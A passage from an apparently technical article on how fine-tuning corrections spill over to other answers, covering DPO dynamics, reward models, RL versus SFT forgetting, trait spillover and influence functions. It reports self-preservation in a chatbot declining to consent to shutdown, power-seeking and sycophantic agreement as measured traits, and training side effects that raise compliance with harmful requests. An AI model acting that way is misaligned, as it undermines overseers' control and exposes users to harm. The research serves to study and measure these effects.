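A still converts changes in logits into changes in log-probabilities. There are now two gradient similarities, because x′ can resemble the prompt followed by the preferred answer, the prompt followed by the rejected answer, or both. G(w) is the SFT gap with w as the right answer, multiplied by β(1 − σ(m)). G(l) is the same quantity with l as the right answer, and the minus sign in front of its term turns a push towards l into a push away from it.

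The factor β(1 − σ(m)) starts at β/2, when the margin m is zero, and falls below β/20 once m reaches 3. DPO therefore makes smaller updates on pairs that the model already separates well.

A comparison can correct a model more precisely than a written answer can. For example, the preferred answer might be "The Earth's mass is about 6 × 10²⁴ kg" and the rejected one the same sentence with 22 as the exponent. Up to the exponent, both answers have the same tokens in the same contexts, so their terms in the formula cancel. The pair gives no training signal for saying "mass" and almost none for using kilograms or being brief, whereas SFT on the better sentence would make all three more likely. The pair still doesn't determine whether the model's answer about Mars should change. But most real pairs also differ in wording, length and layout, and DPO trains on every difference.

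### The squeezing effect

Pushing down the rejected answer can, by itself, make the preferred answer less likely. For example, suppose a prompt has three possible one-token answers, and the model assigns a probability of 0.70 to a favourite that was not part of the comparison, 0.29 to the preferred answer and 0.01 to the rejected one. A step of size 1 that only pushes down the rejected answer lowers its logit by 0.99 and raises each of the other logits by that answer's current probability, so the favourite's logit rises by 0.70 and the preferred answer's by 0.29. The new probabilities are about 0.78, 0.22 and 0.002. Because the rejected answer's probability was only 0.01 to begin with, nearly all of the favourite's gain came from the preferred answer.

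Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. It is worst when the rejected answer was already unlikely, as the second row of this table shows.

| One step of size 1 | Favourite | Preferred | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push down the rejected answer | 0.70 → 0.78 | 0.29 → 0.22 | 0.01 → 0.002 |
| Push down a rejected answer that starts out likelier | 0.50 → 0.68 | 0.20 → 0.20 | 0.30 → 0.12 |
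| Push down the rejected answer and push up the preferred one | 0.70 → 0.47 | 0.29 → 0.53 | 0.01 → 0.002 |

The third row shows DPO on single-token answers. The upward push lowers the favourite's logit by exactly as much as the downward push raises it, so the squeezing cancels and the preferred answer gains. With longer answers, the cancellation ends where the preferred and rejected answers diverge, because each later token of the rejected answer follows a context that the preferred answer doesn't contain. No equal upward push offsets the downward push on those tokens.

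Ren and Sutherland looked for the effect by running DPO on the models from their SFT experiments, now using the rejected answers too. The margin between preferred and rejected answers kept growing, as expected from the loss. Training also lowered the probability of rephrased answers it had not used, and did so faster for rephrasings of the rejected answers than for rephrasings of the preferred ones. The preferred answers themselves also became less probable, and none of the responses tracked during SFT gained probability.

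Ren and Sutherland found that the missing probability had moved to the model's most probable token at each position in the preferred answer. The average log-probability of these tokens, summed over an answer, rose from −113 to −63 in eight passes through the data, a larger rise than SFT had given the preferred answers. A string of most probable tokens isn't necessarily a good answer, and they suggest that this is why some models start repeating phrases after DPO.

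Their counterintuitive remedy was to run SFT on the rejected answers as well as the preferred ones before DPO, so that the rejected answers would no longer be improbable when DPO pushed them down. Before DPO, the model was slightly worse than the ordinary one, winning 47 percent of comparisons judged by ChatGPT. After four passes of DPO, it won 69 percent with ChatGPT as the judge and 60 percent with Claude 3.

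The danger is therefore greatest when the model would hardly ever give the rejected answer, as is common when people or other models wrote it. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) reaches the same conclusion for models that take images as well as text, finding that the factor β(1 − σ(m)) shrinks on such easy pairs, but often not enough.

### When the opposite answer gains

The preferred answer can lose probability even where the squeezing terms cancel. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) used DPO to train three models on one prompt at a time, with single-token answers. Each prompt asked whether the model agreed with a statement. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to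 "Yes" lowered the probability of "Sure" from 0.98 to 0.39 and raised the probabilities of "No" and "Never".

Likelihood displacement is a fall in the probability of the preferred answer during preference training. It is sometimes harmless. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No" cut the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to 0.03, but the lost probability went to variants such as lowercase "yes".

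The table above leaves out this effect because it moves each logit separately. A real model computes a token's logit as the dot product of two vectors, one for the token and one for the context, and training changes the context vector too. DPO moves the context vector in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's vector, which also raises the logit of any other token whose vector points the same way.

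Suppose each token's vector is a single number: −1 for "Yes", 1 for "No" and 2 for "Never". Preferring "No" to "Never" moves the context by 1 − 2 = −1, towards "Yes". The logits change by +1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −2 for "Never". If the three answers started with probabilities of 0.10, 0.80 and 0.10, they end at 0.47, 0.51 and 0.02. The loss improves because "No" is now about 22 times as likely as "Never", up from 8 times. But the opposite answer, "Yes", now has nearly half the probability. If a model arranged exponents by size in this way, a rater's choice of 24 over 26 would favour 22 and every smaller exponent.

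For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a score that predicts displacement:

CHES = ⟨S(w), S(l)⟩ − ‖S(w)‖²,

where S(w) and S(l) add up the model's context vectors over the tokens of each answer. The score is high when the model represents the two answers in similar ways. The derivation treats the context vectors as if training could set each of them freely, which is a strong simplification, but the prediction held when they trained whole models. They sorted a public preference dataset by score, took 512 pairs at each of five levels, and trained on each group separately. The higher the group's score, the further its preferred answers fell. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other, which earlier work had blamed, predicted almost nothing.

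The most worrying result is that training a chatbot to prefer refusals can make it refuse less often. Razin and colleagues had two chatbots each write two answers to every unsafe prompt in a set, and marked refusals as preferable. The chatbots were already fairly cautious, so for over 70 percent of the prompts both answers were refusals, and a reward model picked the better one. Although nothing in the training rewarded helpfulness, it cut the refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4 to 33.4 percent for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5 to 54.8 percent for Gemma-2B-IT. Refusals fell by similar amounts on test prompts not used in training, so the effect spread to related questions.

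Keeping only the 5 percent of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the fall. Adding an SFT term to the loss also prevented it, but filtering the data raised refusals more.

A pair of answers that differs only in the exponent teaches the model less about style, but it may carry more risk of moving probability to a third answer. This is because nearly identical answers have a centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score close to zero, while answers with little in common have a strongly negative one.

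### A correction that spreads twice

When a developer trains a reward model first, the correction can spread at two points. The reward model learns from the raters' comparisons and then scores answers that no rater has seen. Training the language model on those scores also changes its answers to prompts outside that training, because the gradients for different prompts overlap.

Suppose raters prefer 24 to 22 as the exponent in the Earth's mass in kilograms. The reward model may then give 24 the higher score for Mars too, although the right exponent is 23. If the reinforcement learning prompts include a question about the mass of Mars, the language model trains directly on that mistake. Under SFT on the Earth question alone, the answer about Mars would have changed only to the extent that its gradient overlapped with the Earth answer's.

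How the scores spread depends on how the reward model computes them. An explicit reward model computes r = ⟨u, h⟩, a weighted sum of the hidden representation h of the prompt and answer, which is a list of numbers from inside the network. An implicit reward model computes r = β log [P(y) / P_ref(y)], where P(y) is the language model's probability of the answer and P_ref(y) is the frozen starting model's. DPO trains an implicit reward model, since its margin m is the difference between two such scores. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares the two kinds using the same starting language models, data and loss.

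With the hidden representations held fixed, one step on a comparison changes an explicit reward model's score for a new answer in proportion to

⟨h_new, h_w − h_l⟩.

With an explicit reward model, an answer's score rises if its representation is closer to the preferred answer's than to the rejected one's, whatever words it contains. The formula for an implicit reward model has a term for every pair of tokens in the old and new answers. The term's coefficient is positive when the tokens match and can be negative when they don't, so raising the score of one sentence may lower the score of another that means the same.

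In one experiment, researchers trained explicit and implicit reward models on four handwritten answers that agreed with a statement and four that disagreed. Both kinds of model learned to rank these answers perfectly. On paraphrases with different words, the explicit models were right every time and the implicit models about 2 percent of the time. Guessing would have been right 50 percent of the time, so the implicit models had learned nearly the reverse of the intended preference for the new wordings.

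Differences in ordinary data are smaller. The next experiment used six models with 1 to 8 billion weights.

| Trained on | Tested on | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | New chat answers | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Paraphrases and translations | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Other mathematics answers | 98.8% | 51.5% |
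| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

An explicit reward model is therefore better at applying a correction about the Earth to the same question in Spanish, which is in scope. The third row is an exception, and Razin and colleagues leave its cause to future work. They rule out one popular explanation for the weakness of implicit models, which is that these models must learn to produce good answers as well as recognise them. In a test with closed routes through a graph, implicit models distinguished correct routes from incorrect ones with 99.3 percent accuracy but couldn't produce any correct routes.

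The experiment measured how well the models ranked answers, not how much a correction changed answers it should have left alone. Representations that place a Spanish sentence about the Earth near the English one may well place a sentence about Mars nearby too, so a correction about the Earth could also change answers about Mars.

### On-policy training and how much else changes

SFT and ordinary DPO train on a fixed set of answers. Reinforcement learning is usually on-policy, meaning the model answers each prompt itself and training adjusts the probabilities of those answers. Several studies since 2025 have found that this preserves more of what the model could already do.

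Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and software tool use, with either SFT or GRPO. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning that compares several of the model's answers to the same prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. The reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no penalty for moving away from the original model. They trained dozens of models with different settings to compare the methods at equal performance on the new task. Scores on unrelated benchmarks hardly changed under reinforcement learning but dropped substantially under SFT.

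Unlike SFT, GRPO trains on the model's own answers and makes failed answers less likely. To separate the effects of these two differences, Shenfeld and colleagues also tested a method that trains only on the model's own successful answers, and SimPO, a relative of DPO that compares right and wrong answers from outside the model. The first method behaved like GRPO, and SimPO behaved like SFT. This suggests that running DPO on a fixed set of pairs would have side effects closer to those of SFT than to those of GRPO, even though the data are preferences.

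Their explanation uses the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) log [p(y) / q(y)].

Suppose the model gives the right exponent in 30 percent of its answers, in various wordings. The nearest distribution that is always right keeps those answers in their original proportions and gives all others zero probability. Its divergence from the original is log(1/0.3), or about 1.2. If SFT instead moves all the probability to one written sentence that the model would have produced once in a thousand tries, the divergence is log(1000), or about 6.9. Both models now answer the question about the Earth correctly. Shenfeld and colleagues prove, under simplifying conditions, that reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward ends at the nearest solution the model can represent.

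To check whether this divergence matters, the researchers trained a small network to label handwritten digits as odd or even, where any even digit counted as a correct label for an even one. The divergence on the new task explained 96 percent of the variation in how much the network forgot about another task, classifying pictures of clothing. In the language models, it explained 71 percent. Measures of how far the weights moved explained only 34 to 58 percent, which fits the earlier result that small weight changes can still cause spillover. The researchers also worked out the nearest set of correct labels by hand, and SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. So the extra forgetting came from the choice of answers rather than from SFT itself.

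That makes one finding in *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) puzzling. Chen and colleagues compared methods on Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion weights and also found that reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than SFT. One of their SFT runs used only correct answers that the original model had produced. Those answers come from exactly the nearest distribution, yet for a similar gain on the task, this run caused considerably more forgetting than reinforcement learning did. Perhaps a model trained for two passes over a fixed sample learns those particular sentences instead of the distribution behind them. Generating new answers at the start of each pass reduced the forgetting substantially, which is consistent with that guess, and it takes much less computation than generating them at every step.

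A reward can also ignore style, which SFT on a written answer can't do. In *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics*, Liang, Jin and colleagues (2026) analyse a simple linear model that can word each answer in several ways, such as "4", "four" and "The answer is 4". They split each update into a part that changes which answer the model gives and a part that changes how the model words it. The first part points in the same direction for SFT and reinforcement learning. But with SFT the model also learns the teacher's favourite wording, and under certain conditions this alone makes it wrong on an earlier task, even though every training example was correct. With reinforcement learning, the model starts with no preference among wordings and doesn't develop one.

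In the Earth example, rewarding the right exponent would not change how brief the model's answers are, provided the reward depends only on correctness. But a reward model trained on human choices will usually also score some styles higher than others. If raters liked short answers, the language model will learn to give short answers regardless of how it samples.

The advantage of on-policy training has limits even with a clean reward. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, trained a model that handles images and text on five recent reasoning tasks, one after another. They measured its accuracy on each task right after training on it and again after all five. Average accuracy fell from 62.8 to 40.3 percent with SFT and from 59.3 to 48.5 percent with GRPO. On eleven general benchmarks, the original model averaged 59.5, the SFT model 44.9 and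 the GRPO model 53.1. Reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than SFT in this test too, but its six-point loss on the general benchmarks was not negligible.

Luo and colleagues also argue that the effect on an old task depends on how much the answers to its own prompts have changed, so divergence on the new task is the wrong thing to watch. The new prompts indicate that change only if they are similar enough to the old ones. A model can keep its answers about planets close to the original and still write very different sonnets. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) gives a small example of the problem, using a different measure of distance. An SFT run and an on-policy run had moved almost equally far from the original model, but one retained 83 percent of its earlier performance and the other 95 percent.

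Training a model on its own answers isn't sufficient either, because the training target also matters. In on-policy self-distillation, the model writes the answers and a teacher that shares its weights supplies a target for every token. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) proves that this generally changes the model more than is necessary to reach the same success rate. Similarly, those chatbots in the refusal experiment had written both answers in every preference pair, and DPO still made them less safe.

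These comparisons of SFT and reinforcement learning mostly used automatic correctness checks and measured losses on broad benchmarks. They give a developer some reason to expect on-policy training to do less damage to unrelated abilities, but they don't show what happens to a model's answer about Mars when a person corrects its answer about Earth.

On-policy training also needs the model to produce the right answer sometimes. In Liang and colleagues' model, the step towards the right answer is the SFT step multiplied by the probability the language model already gives that answer. If that probability were 30 percent, the step towards the exponent 24 would be about a third of the SFT step. If it were one in a million, the step would be practically zero, and someone would have to write out the right answer.

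## How the spread of a correction is measured

To measure how a correction affects answers to other prompts, a developer asks the model a fixed set of other questions, called a probe set, before and after training. None of these questions may appear in the training data. The difference between the two rounds of answers is the spillover. A good test separates the part of this difference caused by the correction from the parts caused by chance and by effects that almost any further training would have had.

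### A probe set for the Earth

Here is a small probe set for the Earth example, assuming that only the one number was wrong.

| Kind of probe | Example | Answer before | Answer wanted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | How heavy is our planet, in kilograms? | 6 × 10²² | 6 × 10²⁴ |
| Entailed question | How many times the Moon's mass is the Earth's? | 0.8 | 81 |
| Same question, other subject | What is the mass of Mars? | 6.4 × 10²³ kg | No change |
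| Same subject, other question | How long is the Earth's year? | 365 days | No change |
| Unrelated request | Write a sonnet about autumn | A sonnet | One much like it |

Someone has to fill in the last column before training, because once the results are known, it is too easy to find an interpretation of the correction under which the answer about Mars should have changed.

The rows are ordered roughly from most to least closely related to the correction, but they don't follow a single scale, since the question about Mars shares more words with the correction than the entailed question does. Each row needs its own result, because an average over all rows could hide the fact that the model now answers wrongly about every other planet. A real test also needs many questions per row, and benchmarks such as RippleEdits already include entailed questions.

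The right answers within a row should also vary. Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2025), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, tested four models with up to 7 billion weights before and after training on a general set of human preferences. One test measured how often each model agreed with 1,152 prejudiced statements, and the rate rose from less than 40 percent before the training to more than 80 percent after it. Another test described 983 immoral acts and asked whether each was against human morality. The models wrongly said no 56.8 percent of the time before the training and about 40 percent afterward.

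The models may have appeared more prejudiced and better at ethics only because they had become more likely to say yes. Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju suggest something close to this for the first test, that the training made the models more inclined to agree with users. Adding harmless acts to the second test, so that the right answer was sometimes no, would show how much the models had learned about wrongdoing.

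They also tested the models after supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers, before the training on comparisons. Most of the rise in prejudice had already happened by then, which tests only at the start and end of training would not have shown.

### What to score

The most direct method is to sample answers and mark them right or wrong. This measures what users will see, but small changes take many samples to detect. In the toy case with two exponents, one training step on the Earth prompt raised the probability of 24 on the Mars prompt from 2 to 4.3 percent. A developer would need about 900 answers from each version of the model to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 percent significance level.

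A developer with access to the model's probabilities can measure the change without sampling answers, but has to choose which text to measure it on. After training on a short answer, the model may give its old, longer sentence about Mars a lower probability even though it would still state the same mass. Long texts also have lower probabilities than short ones, so Matelsky and colleagues divided each sentence's log-probability by its number of tokens. This makes sentences of different lengths comparable, but a change in one important token then has little effect on the result. If the log-probability of the exponent rises by 2 in a sentence of twenty tokens, the average rises by only 0.1. It is cleaner to compare the probabilities of two sentences about Mars that differ only in the exponent.

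Multiple-choice questions reduce the answer to a single letter, whose probability is easy to measure. However, the letters a model picks and the answers it writes in prose can change independently. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) describes training models to pick answer letters in opinion surveys, and notes that this should not drastically change their free-form answers.

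Tone and caution have no right answer to check against, so researchers usually have another language model rate them. Its ratings may reflect an answer's length or politeness instead of the trait being measured. Unusable answers also complicate the ratings. In a 2026 post on the Alignment Forum, Rosser and Lee compared Olmo 3 7B, an open model, before and after they trained it on chat data. Only 14.5 percent of the earlier model's answers counted as usable, against 49 percent of the later one's. When they started the earlier model's text with "Okay", its scores on most behaviours moved closer to the later model's. So part of the apparent change in character came from the trained model staying on the question more often.

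### A control model

Suppose correct answers about Mars fall from 90 to 70 percent after the Earth correction. To find out how much of this drop the correction caused, the developer trains another copy of the original model on neutral data, such as questions about cookery and history. The number of examples, their length and format, and the training settings should match. If the neutral copy's score on the Mars questions falls to 80 percent, 10 of the 20 lost points are due to the correction. Training several neutral copies would show how much that score varies by chance.

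The neutral answers should also come from the same writer as the corrections. Hunter and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on answers that three other models had written without special instructions. Llama's character traits shifted towards the writer's. The correlation was 0.90 when Qwen3-8B had written the answers and 0.71 when GPT-4.1 mini had. With Nemotron as the writer it was only 0.38, which could have arisen by chance. If a person writes the corrections and a chatbot writes the control data, the comparison will partly measure the difference between the two writers.

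A third copy, trained on an error in the opposite direction, would strengthen the test further. If a copy trained to give 6 × 10²⁰ kg as the Earth's mass also gives a larger mass for Mars, as the corrected copy does, the shift can't be due to the direction of the correction.

### Twenty-four traits, each tested against the others

The most systematic measurement of spillover so far is the October 2026 study by Hunter and colleagues. It concerns traits, so its results apply more to corrections of a model's manner than to corrections of facts, such as the mass of a planet, but the same design would work for facts.

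The researchers wrote 50 training questions and at least 100 test questions for each of 24 traits, including agreeableness, risk affinity, power-seeking and a tendency to claim sentience. For each question, they prepared one answer that strongly showed the trait and one that showed little of it. Then they had a judge model rate every answer on all the other traits, and they replaced questions that mixed several traits. Otherwise, a question meant to measure narcissism might also measure power-seeking, and the two traits would appear to affect each other.

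The researchers strengthened each trait in turn and measured all 24 traits after each treatment. To strengthen a trait, they used an instruction, examples in the prompt, SFT, or GRPO with the judge's rating as the reward. They tested three models: the chatbot Qwen3.5-9B, its pretrained version and Nemotron-3-Super-120B. Not every method suits every model, since a pretrained model has no system prompt to hold the instruction.

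The judge first decided whether an answer gave any evidence about the trait, then rated it from 0 to 100. Each rating s became

log[(s + 0.5) / (100.5 − s)].

This transformation stretches the ends of the scale, where ratings have little room to move. A rise in rating from 50 to 60 adds 0.40 to the transformed value, while a rise from 89 to 99 adds 2.14. A trait's score is the average of the transformed values over its test questions, divided by their standard deviation so that different traits are comparable. The spillover from trait A to trait B is the change in B's score after the treatment for A.

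The results form a matrix, with a row for each treated trait and a column for each measured one. The diagonal entries are the intended changes, and the other entries are spillover.

Hunter and colleagues excluded treatments that did not change the trait they targeted. For each of the remaining 237, they divided the average change in the other traits by the change in the target, and the median ratio was 0.27. With every method, including the two that leave the weights unchanged, treatments that changed their target more also caused more spillover.

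A quarter is probably an overestimate of how much the treatments changed unrelated traits. The average ignores the direction of each change, so random errors add up instead of cancelling, and a treatment with no side effects would still score above zero. Some pairs of traits, such as power-seeking and self-preservation, are also related in meaning.

The researchers then looked for ways to predict the spillover from supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The table gives the rank correlation between each prediction and the measured spillover.

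| Basis of the prediction | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| The same SFT on the other two models | 0.71 |
| An instruction in the prompt of the same model | 0.58 |
| The average effect of SFT on other traits | 0.58 |
| The best forecasts by Claude Opus 5.5 | about 0.35 |
| SFT on neutral data | 0.34 |
| How the traits go together in people | 0.32 |
| The model's own forecast | 0.24 |
| The same pair of traits in reverse | 0.18 |

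A trial run on another model is therefore the best guide to how a correction will spread, and a small model could presumably stand in for a large one, using less compute. But the trial runs and the real runs used the same 50 answers, so part of the agreement between models may come from the data. An answer written to show cooperation also has a tone, a length and perhaps some coldness, and every model trained on it will pick these up.

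Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, could read all the test questions and the judge's instructions but none of the results. It did about as well without a theory to guide it as with the best theory the researchers supplied. One of the supplied theories was the persona account, according to which training shifts a model between characters it learned in pretraining.

The linear picture of training predicts that two examples affect each other's losses equally. Trait scores are not losses, so we shouldn't expect exact symmetry here, but the correlation of 0.18 in the last row of the table is very low. For GRPO it was 0.56. Because of this asymmetry, a developer who trains a model to be spiteful and notes which harmless traits rise can't conclude that SFT on those traits would make a model spiteful.

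### What drift does to a result

The average effect of training on other traits predicts the spillover from SFT on a given trait surprisingly well. To predict how training on cooperation affects narcissism, Hunter and colleagues averaged the changes in narcissism after training on each trait except those two. This average, which they call average drift, had a correlation of 0.58 with the real spillover, so a large part of the pattern would have appeared whichever trait they had trained.

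In Qwen3.5-9B, drift made the model claim sentience more often, comply with more harmful requests and show less care for the user. These changes shifted the model back towards its pretrained version. Across the 24 traits, drift correlated at 0.88 with the difference between the pretrained version and the chatbot, and at 0.72 after adjusting for a general pull towards the middle of the scale. One explanation is that any fine-tuning partly undoes the training that turned the model into a chatbot.

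As a more direct control, Hunter and colleagues also trained three copies of each model on neutral datasets. In Qwen3.5-9B, the shift in these copies was about half the size of typical spillover. The results of the two controls were only moderately correlated (0.46) and differed a good deal in size.

| Change in Qwen3.5-9B | Drift | Neutral data |
|---|---|---|
| Claims to be sentient | +0.72 | +0.15 |
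| Complies with harmful requests | +0.56 | +0.15 |
| Cares about the user | −0.99 | −0.34 |

The choice of control can change how large an effect appears. Training for cooperation raised compliance with harmful requests by an average of 0.84 across the three models. If the drift in Qwen3.5-9B is typical, two-thirds of that rise was unrelated to cooperation. With the neutral data as the control, the unrelated share was less than a fifth. The neutral control seems the better one to subtract. Drift is an average over particular traits, so if several of them make a model more compliant, their effects are counted as drift too.

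A study without a control can't tell whether a shift in a model's answers came from what the model was taught or from the fine-tuning itself. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) trained one model to prefer coastal sports teams and another to prefer Southern ones, expecting the first to become more liberal and the second more conservative. Both models' political answers moved well away from the original model's, but usually in similar ways and with no clear lean to either side. If Terry had trained only one of them, it would have been easy to attribute any shift in the expected direction to the sports teams.

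The survey study has the same weakness. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* reports a matrix in which each row is a training topic, such as religion or gender, and each column is a test topic. Training on any topic brought the models' answers closer to people's answers on the others, with one exception. The paper explains this by the overlap between topics, since some questions about religion also concern politics. But drift would also produce a matrix in which nearly every cell has the same sign. The models might have learned only that people's survey answers are more varied than their own. Training on the same questions with the answers shuffled between them would test this.

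Opposite training sets sometimes give opposite results. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) compares models trained on mild left-wing or right-wing views about the economy. The right-wing model attributed racial disparities mainly to skills and preferences, while the left-wing model defended the threat of violence as a means of redistribution. Drift alone can't explain that contrast. But these answers came from leading questions designed to bring out extreme views, so they don't show how often an ordinary user would see them.

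### How far political views and implanted facts travel

A probe set ordered by distance can also show whether spillover fades gradually or stops abruptly. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, a study for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, used this approach to test models fine-tuned on either liberal or conservative conversations. The probes were direct political questions, broader questions about worldview, and a practical task that measures gender bias. The shift in the models' responses faded as the probes got further from the training data, but it still affected their behaviour on the practical task.

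Researchers trained models on synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis, written to resemble pretraining text. This changed the sentiment of the models' answers to directly related questions, but not their answers to loosely related questions or their behaviour on practical tasks.

The study concludes that stated preferences carry over to actions more readily than beliefs implanted as facts. This is plausible, but the two experiments also differed in topic and in the form of the training text, with preferences taught through conversations and facts through documents. Conversations are closer to the way people later use a chatbot, so the form alone might account for the result. The Earth correction falls between the two cases because it teaches a fact through a chat answer. Training one model on conversations about the Earth's mass and another on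 encyclopedia articles about it would separate the effect of form from that of content.

### Working backwards from an answer

In all these tests, the researchers know what they trained on and look for the answers that changed. A developer who trains on thousands of corrections at once may instead find that the model now answers questions about Mars incorrectly, and any of the corrections could be the cause. Removing each correction in turn and retraining would show which one was responsible, but would take an impractical amount of computation. Influence functions, a statistical technique from the 1970s, estimate the effect of each removal from a single trained model.

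Suppose a model has one weight θ and a training loss of ½hθ², so the best value of θ is zero and h is the curvature of the loss. Adding a new example with a small importance ε, whose loss has slope g, moves the minimum to where hθ + εg = 0, which is θ = −εg/h. The example therefore moves the weight further if its loss is steep, and less far if the original loss curves sharply.

With many weights, the curvature becomes a matrix H, the Hessian. The influence of a training example z on some quantity f, such as the log-probability of a wrong mass for Mars, is

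I(z) = −∇f · H⁻¹∇L(z).

Without H⁻¹, this would be the gradient dot product from the one-step formula for spillover. H⁻¹ accounts for how much each change in the weights would raise the loss on the other training data.

For a large model, H has far too many entries to compute. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) found a workable approximation and applied it to pretrained models with up to 52 billion weights. The largest model previously analysed this way had 300 million. In one answer they studied, a chatbot declined to consent to being shut down. For a model with 810 million weights, the most influential training texts shared words such as "continue existing" with this answer but were otherwise irrelevant. For the largest model, they shared the answer's theme, and the most influential was a scene from a novel where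 the computer Hal seems lonely and pleads with the crew to stay.

The researchers also translated the exchange into Korean and Turkish and measured how much the same English texts influenced it. Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data*, a summary of the work, reports that this influence grew considerably stronger with model size. This qualifies the finding that changes in the much smaller Phi-3 spread mainly through shared words, since changes in larger models may spread more through meaning.

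At every model size, a text had a noticeable influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the answer. If corrections behave the same way, training on "6 × 10²⁴ kg is the mass of the Earth" would do little to change the model's answer to "What is the mass of the Earth?"

Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that the classical formula assumes training has reached a single best solution, which never happens with a language model. Their version instead estimates the effect of a small change close to the current weights, but they did not test how well that estimate matches real retraining. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, found that influence functions did poorly in most of their tests. They attribute this to the approximations, to uncertain convergence, and to the definition itself, because a change in the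 weights need not produce a corresponding change in behaviour.

### Tracing mistakes in preference data

Results have been better for the narrower job of finding bad comparisons in a reward model's training data. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, start with a small validation set of trusted comparisons and compute how much each training comparison raises or lowers the reward model's loss on that set. If a reward model had started to favour a wrong mass for Mars, the validation set would contain correct comparisons about Mars, and the training comparisons that raise the loss most would be suspected of being wrong.

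To test the influence score on labels known to be wrong, they took 15,000 comparisons of chatbot answers and flipped 6.56 percent of the labels to favour the longer answer. In another set, they flipped 4.17 percent to favour the more flattering answer. They then trained reward models based on Llama-3-8B on these data. When the score was used to compare a flipped example with an untouched one, it ranked the flipped one as more harmful 80 percent of the time in the length set and 71 percent in the flattery set. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time, and other scoring methods reached about 60 percent.

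The method was also run on the original data, without any flipped labels. People checked the 100 most suspicious comparisons and judged 47 to be mislabelled, compared with 13 in a random 100. This suggests that the method finds real errors, although 38 of the 100 most suspicious comparisons had correct labels.

The success rate depends on the validation set. Fifty comparisons were enough, but the success rate for length fell from 80 to 62 percent when Min and colleagues took the validation comparisons from a different dataset.

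Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback to Improve Alignment*, avoid the Hessian by representing each comparison as the difference between the reward model's internal features for the two answers. Given a bad answer, they look for a small group of nearby comparisons whose weighted average best matches its features. They then train the reward model to unlearn that group, and use the updated reward model to retrain the language model on the prompts that got bad answers, with a penalty for changing its answers to other prompts.

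Both methods trace a bad answer to the reward model's data. In reinforcement learning, the answers a language model trains on change as the model changes, so an early correction also affects which examples come later. Most earlier influence estimates assume a fixed dataset and leave out these delayed effects. *RL-IF* (2026) extends the estimates to include them.

### Checking the suspects by retraining

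The best check on any of these methods is to remove the training examples the method identifies as the cause, retrain the model, and compare the result with that of removing the same number of examples at random. The company Goodfire did this for a side effect of DPO in the open model OLMo 2 7B. After DPO, the model often complied with harmful requests that it had previously refused if they came with a formatting instruction, such as a limit of fifty words.

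Goodfire's 2026 study *Probe-Based Data Attribution* uses the model's activations, the numbers its layers compute as it processes text. The researchers subtracted the activations for a refusal from those for a compliant answer and averaged the differences over 150 requests to get a direction that represents the side effect. They did the same subtraction for the preferred and rejected answers in each of the 378,000 training pairs, then ranked the pairs by how closely their differences matched that direction. Removing the top 30,000 pairs and repeating DPO cut harmful answers by 63 percent. Swapping the preferred and rejected answers in those pairs instead cut them by 78 percent, so many of the labels were probably wrong. For large removals, this method worked better than a gradient-based ranking or a judge model, and it cost about $30, compared with $320 and $500.

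Rosser and Lee had much less success with broader habits. They trained Olmo 3 on 25,000 chat examples, then used influence functions, a judge model and activation-based methods to look for the examples responsible for behaviours such as presenting both sides or telling users that their feelings are valid. Removing the 10 percent of examples ranked most responsible generally had no more effect than removing 10 percent at random. Fewer than 0.2 percent of the examples contained words like "valid" and "feelings" together. When they deleted every bold marker from the training data, the model still used bold type as often as before. The main exception was refusal, which filtering did reduce.

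Rosser and Lee trained a model on 6,000 ordinary examples mixed with 6,000 examples of reckless financial advice. The model gave harmful answers on other subjects too, and harmful answers made up 18.7 percent of the total. Removing the 6,000 examples that a judge model ranked as most suspicious reduced this to zero. Using influence functions to choose which examples to remove reduced it only to 12.2 percent, compared with 13.9 percent for random removal.

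Training on coding problems alone also produced several of the broad habits, including a liberal lean. This looks like drift, where almost any chat training brings out a style the model already had. If so, no particular examples caused these habits. Attribution, which traces a behaviour to specific training examples, is more likely to work when the behaviour depends on particular data, as giving a wrong mass for Mars might.

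Influence functions can also pick the wrong examples because of superficial similarities. *Concept Influence* (2026) describes them highlighting texts about law or tax merely because the prompt contained such terms. The paper gets better results by tracing a general concept instead of one particular answer.

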